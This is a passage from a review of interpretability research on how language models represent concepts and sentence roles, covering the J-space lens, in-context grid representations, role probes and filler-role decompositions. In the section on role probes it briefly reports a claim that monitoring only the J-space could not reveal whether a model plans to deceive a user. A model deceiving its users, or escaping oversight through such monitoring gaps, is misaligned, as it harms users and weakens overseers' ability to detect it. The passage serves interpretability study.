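For example, suppose each vector has only two numbers. On average, raising the first number in hₜ by 1 raises the second number in the final vector by 1, and raising the second number in hₜ by 1 raises the first number in the final vector by 2. If the model calculates the score for "spider" as the first final number plus three times the second, the direction for "spider" in the earlier layer is (3, 2), and an activation of (1, 1) scores 3 + 2 = 5 on it.

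Averaging over many texts removes effects that depend on one context, leaving a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space contains recognisable concepts from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. About 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the activations.

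### Concepts that a model can report and reason with

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the answer changed to "6".

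In 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the swaps don't work just because the "ant" direction already contains some of the answer "6". The model seems to use the animal to find the number.

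The J-space affected the model's answers much more than its size would suggest. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the part outside did so on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when they held the relevant J-space components fixed.

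Many different computations can use the same direction. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and badly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way.

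The clearest evidence about which representations a model uses comes from an experiment on a Spanish passage that never names its language. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, and the table shows the results.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
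| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches to another language (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The J-lens showed "Spanish" in all of these tasks, but the model used that direction only for the first three. It must have used other information about the language to continue the passage. A representation can therefore be present during two tasks but affect the answer in only one, so a single successful intervention doesn't show that a model uses it in general.

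Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version of this test, the model could answer almost none of the questions with an unstated step, and it got worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. It could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts.

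On ordinary documents, most next-token predictions changed little. Those that changed a lot often depended on something the text only implied, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. This fits Branwen's view that simple patterns account for most of a model's success and that knowledge of the world matters for the rest.

### How far the workspace comparison goes

The study's title refers to global workspace theory. According to this theory, most processing in the brain happens outside awareness, and people can report and reason about the small part that enters a shared "workspace" that many other processes can read from. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see "several points of close similarity" between the J-space and this workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has experiences. They note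 that information in the brain's workspace circulates in loops, while in a transformer it passes through the layers only once for each token.

The J-lens probably misses many concepts. It has directions only for single tokens, so a concept that takes several words to express has no direction of its own, and the lens can't detect a concept that the model never puts into words. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* similarly distinguishes the J-space from the "cognitive space" that researchers hope it approximates.

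In *J-space, open models*, Elie applied the lens to several open models and found the same division into early, middle and late layers. Changes to the middle layers affected the output for less time than changes to earlier layers, though for longer than changes to the last ones. One might expect changes to the middle layers to have the longest effect if those layers keep concepts available. The evidence is weak because an AI agent ran most of the experiments and Elie claims no expertise in the field.

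### A grid that the model doesn't use

Models can also form new representations from a prompt and then fail to use them. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on the squares of a grid, then moved at random between neighbouring squares and listed the word on each. They gave the model only this long list, not the grid. As the list grew, the distances between the model's vectors for the words came to resemble the distances between the words on the grid.

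Lepori and colleagues call a representation "deployable" in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and "inert" if it doesn't. They tested four open models in two ways to find out which applied here.

In the first test, the model had to name a possible next word in the walk. It usually succeeded when the walk was part of its own reply and it only had to continue. It often failed when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The grid was equally clear in the model's activations in both cases.

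In the second test, the models received pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "move two squares down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. They struggled on most grids. At best, they got about 40 percent right on a four-by-four grid, where picking a random neighbour would be right about 30 percent of the time for a rule that moves one square. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75 percent right on that grid, so they could learn the rule but had trouble applying it to a grid they had inferred themselves. Leading models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did somewhat better, but not reliably.

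Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) that worked examples improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. Each example contained a new walk, pairs of words that illustrated the rule, and the correct answer. The names of fruits were in different places each time, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one grid to the next. Examples with a different shape of grid also improved accuracy.

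Linear probes could tell which fruits were neighbours about equally well with and without the examples, so the examples didn't make the grid any clearer in the model's activations. But probes trained on activations from prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, so the model had stored the grid along different directions. Compared with removing the same number of random directions, removing the grid also did more harm when the prompt contained examples. This suggests the examples led the model to use the grid more, although Matsutani and colleagues did not compare the grid with other information that matters for the task.

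One explanation is that later layers read only certain directions in the model's activations. A researcher can train a probe to read almost any direction, but the model's own weights stay fixed, so it may be unable to use a grid stored along directions that those layers don't read. A low score on a task like Patel and Pavlick's missing compass points therefore doesn't prove that a model has no map of the compass directions. The model may have the information and not use it, as with the pumpkins in Japan.

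### Who treated whom

A list of active concepts isn't enough to represent a sentence. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts, but the doctor and the nurse swap roles. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space records these roles in three open models. They used linear probes to predict who had acted on whom from the activations at the end of a sentence, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

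| Activations available to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) | Gemma-3-27B-IT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Outside the J-space | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| J-space | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |
| Random directions of similar number | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |

Dawlah and colleagues conclude that someone who monitored only the J-space couldn't tell whether a model planned to deceive a user or the user planned to deceive the model. But the high scores in the table come from probes trained and tested on the same pairs of people. When they trained the probes on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested them on a third, accuracy fell below chance even when the probes used all the activations. At the token for the person, accuracy was only about 59 to 64 percent. These probes therefore provide little evidence of a general representation of who acts and who is acted upon.

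The interventions were inconclusive too. Pushing the activations towards one role changed which person the model assigned to it no more than pushing them along unrelated directions did. But a separate check suggested the edits may have been too weak. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at the person's token lowered Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 percent, though the model could still usually identify which person matched a description. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles. So in at least one model, the J-space seems to help with roles even though a probe can barely read them from it.

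### Fillers and roles

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a more specific idea about how a model could store roles. If a model only added the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it couldn't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". In 1990, Paul Smolensky, a coauthor of the study, proposed combining each word, or "filler", with its role before adding.

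Suppose that the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the one for "dogs" is (3, 1), while the role of subject is (1, 0) and that of object is (0, 1). To combine a filler with a role, multiply the whole filler by each number in the role. "Cats" as subject becomes (1, 2, 0, 0), and "dogs" as object becomes (0, 0, 3, 1). Their sum is (1, 2, 3, 1), whereas "dogs chase cats" gives (3, 1, 1, 2). In general, with fillers fᵢ and roles rᵢ, the formula is

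vector = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where ⊗ stands for this way of combining them, and W and b reshape the result to match the network's activations.

McCoy and colleagues choose a set of roles and train the formula to approximate the network's activations. They then replace those activations with the formula's vectors. If the network still gives the right answers, the formula has captured the information the network needs.

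They first tried this on small networks that copied or rearranged lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, every kind of network still gave the right answer at least 97 percent of the time on average. They then tested the vectors for full stops in seven language models, including the largest version of GPT-2. A separate network learned to reconstruct the preceding sentence from the full stop's vector. It also reconstructed simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", perfectly from the formula's vectors. For more complex sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, so the full stops' vectors seem to record mainly word order. This experiment also couldn't show that the language models used the information, because a separate network reconstructed the sentences.

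McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20b, the smaller of the open models OpenAI released in 2025, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the input, except those for text that was the same in every prompt. When the replacements used roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object", the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points. Replacements that treated the input as an unordered collection of words worked less well.

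They also edited individual parts of these vectors. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model then responded as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives worked 98 percent of the time, and 31 kinds of edit worked about 90 percent of the time on average. In two of the grammar tasks, edits that followed the structure of the sentence worked much better than edits that followed only word order.

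A model might still have a separate, unrelated vector for every combination of word and role, such as "scientist as subject". To check this, McCoy and colleagues trained the formula without certain combinations and then tested it on them. If the combinations were unrelated, the formula could only guess which leftover word belonged in which leftover role, and it would get three new combinations all right one time in six. It did substantially better than this for the full stops, so the models seem to combine words with roles systematically.

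This is the strongest evidence so far that language models represent sentence structure as well as concepts. However, the researchers supplied the roles, and the formula may contain distinctions that the models don't make. The formula also describes how a model stores its input, not how it computes an answer. A model could represent the order of the numbers in "226 − 68" this way and still use a bag of heuristics to subtract them.
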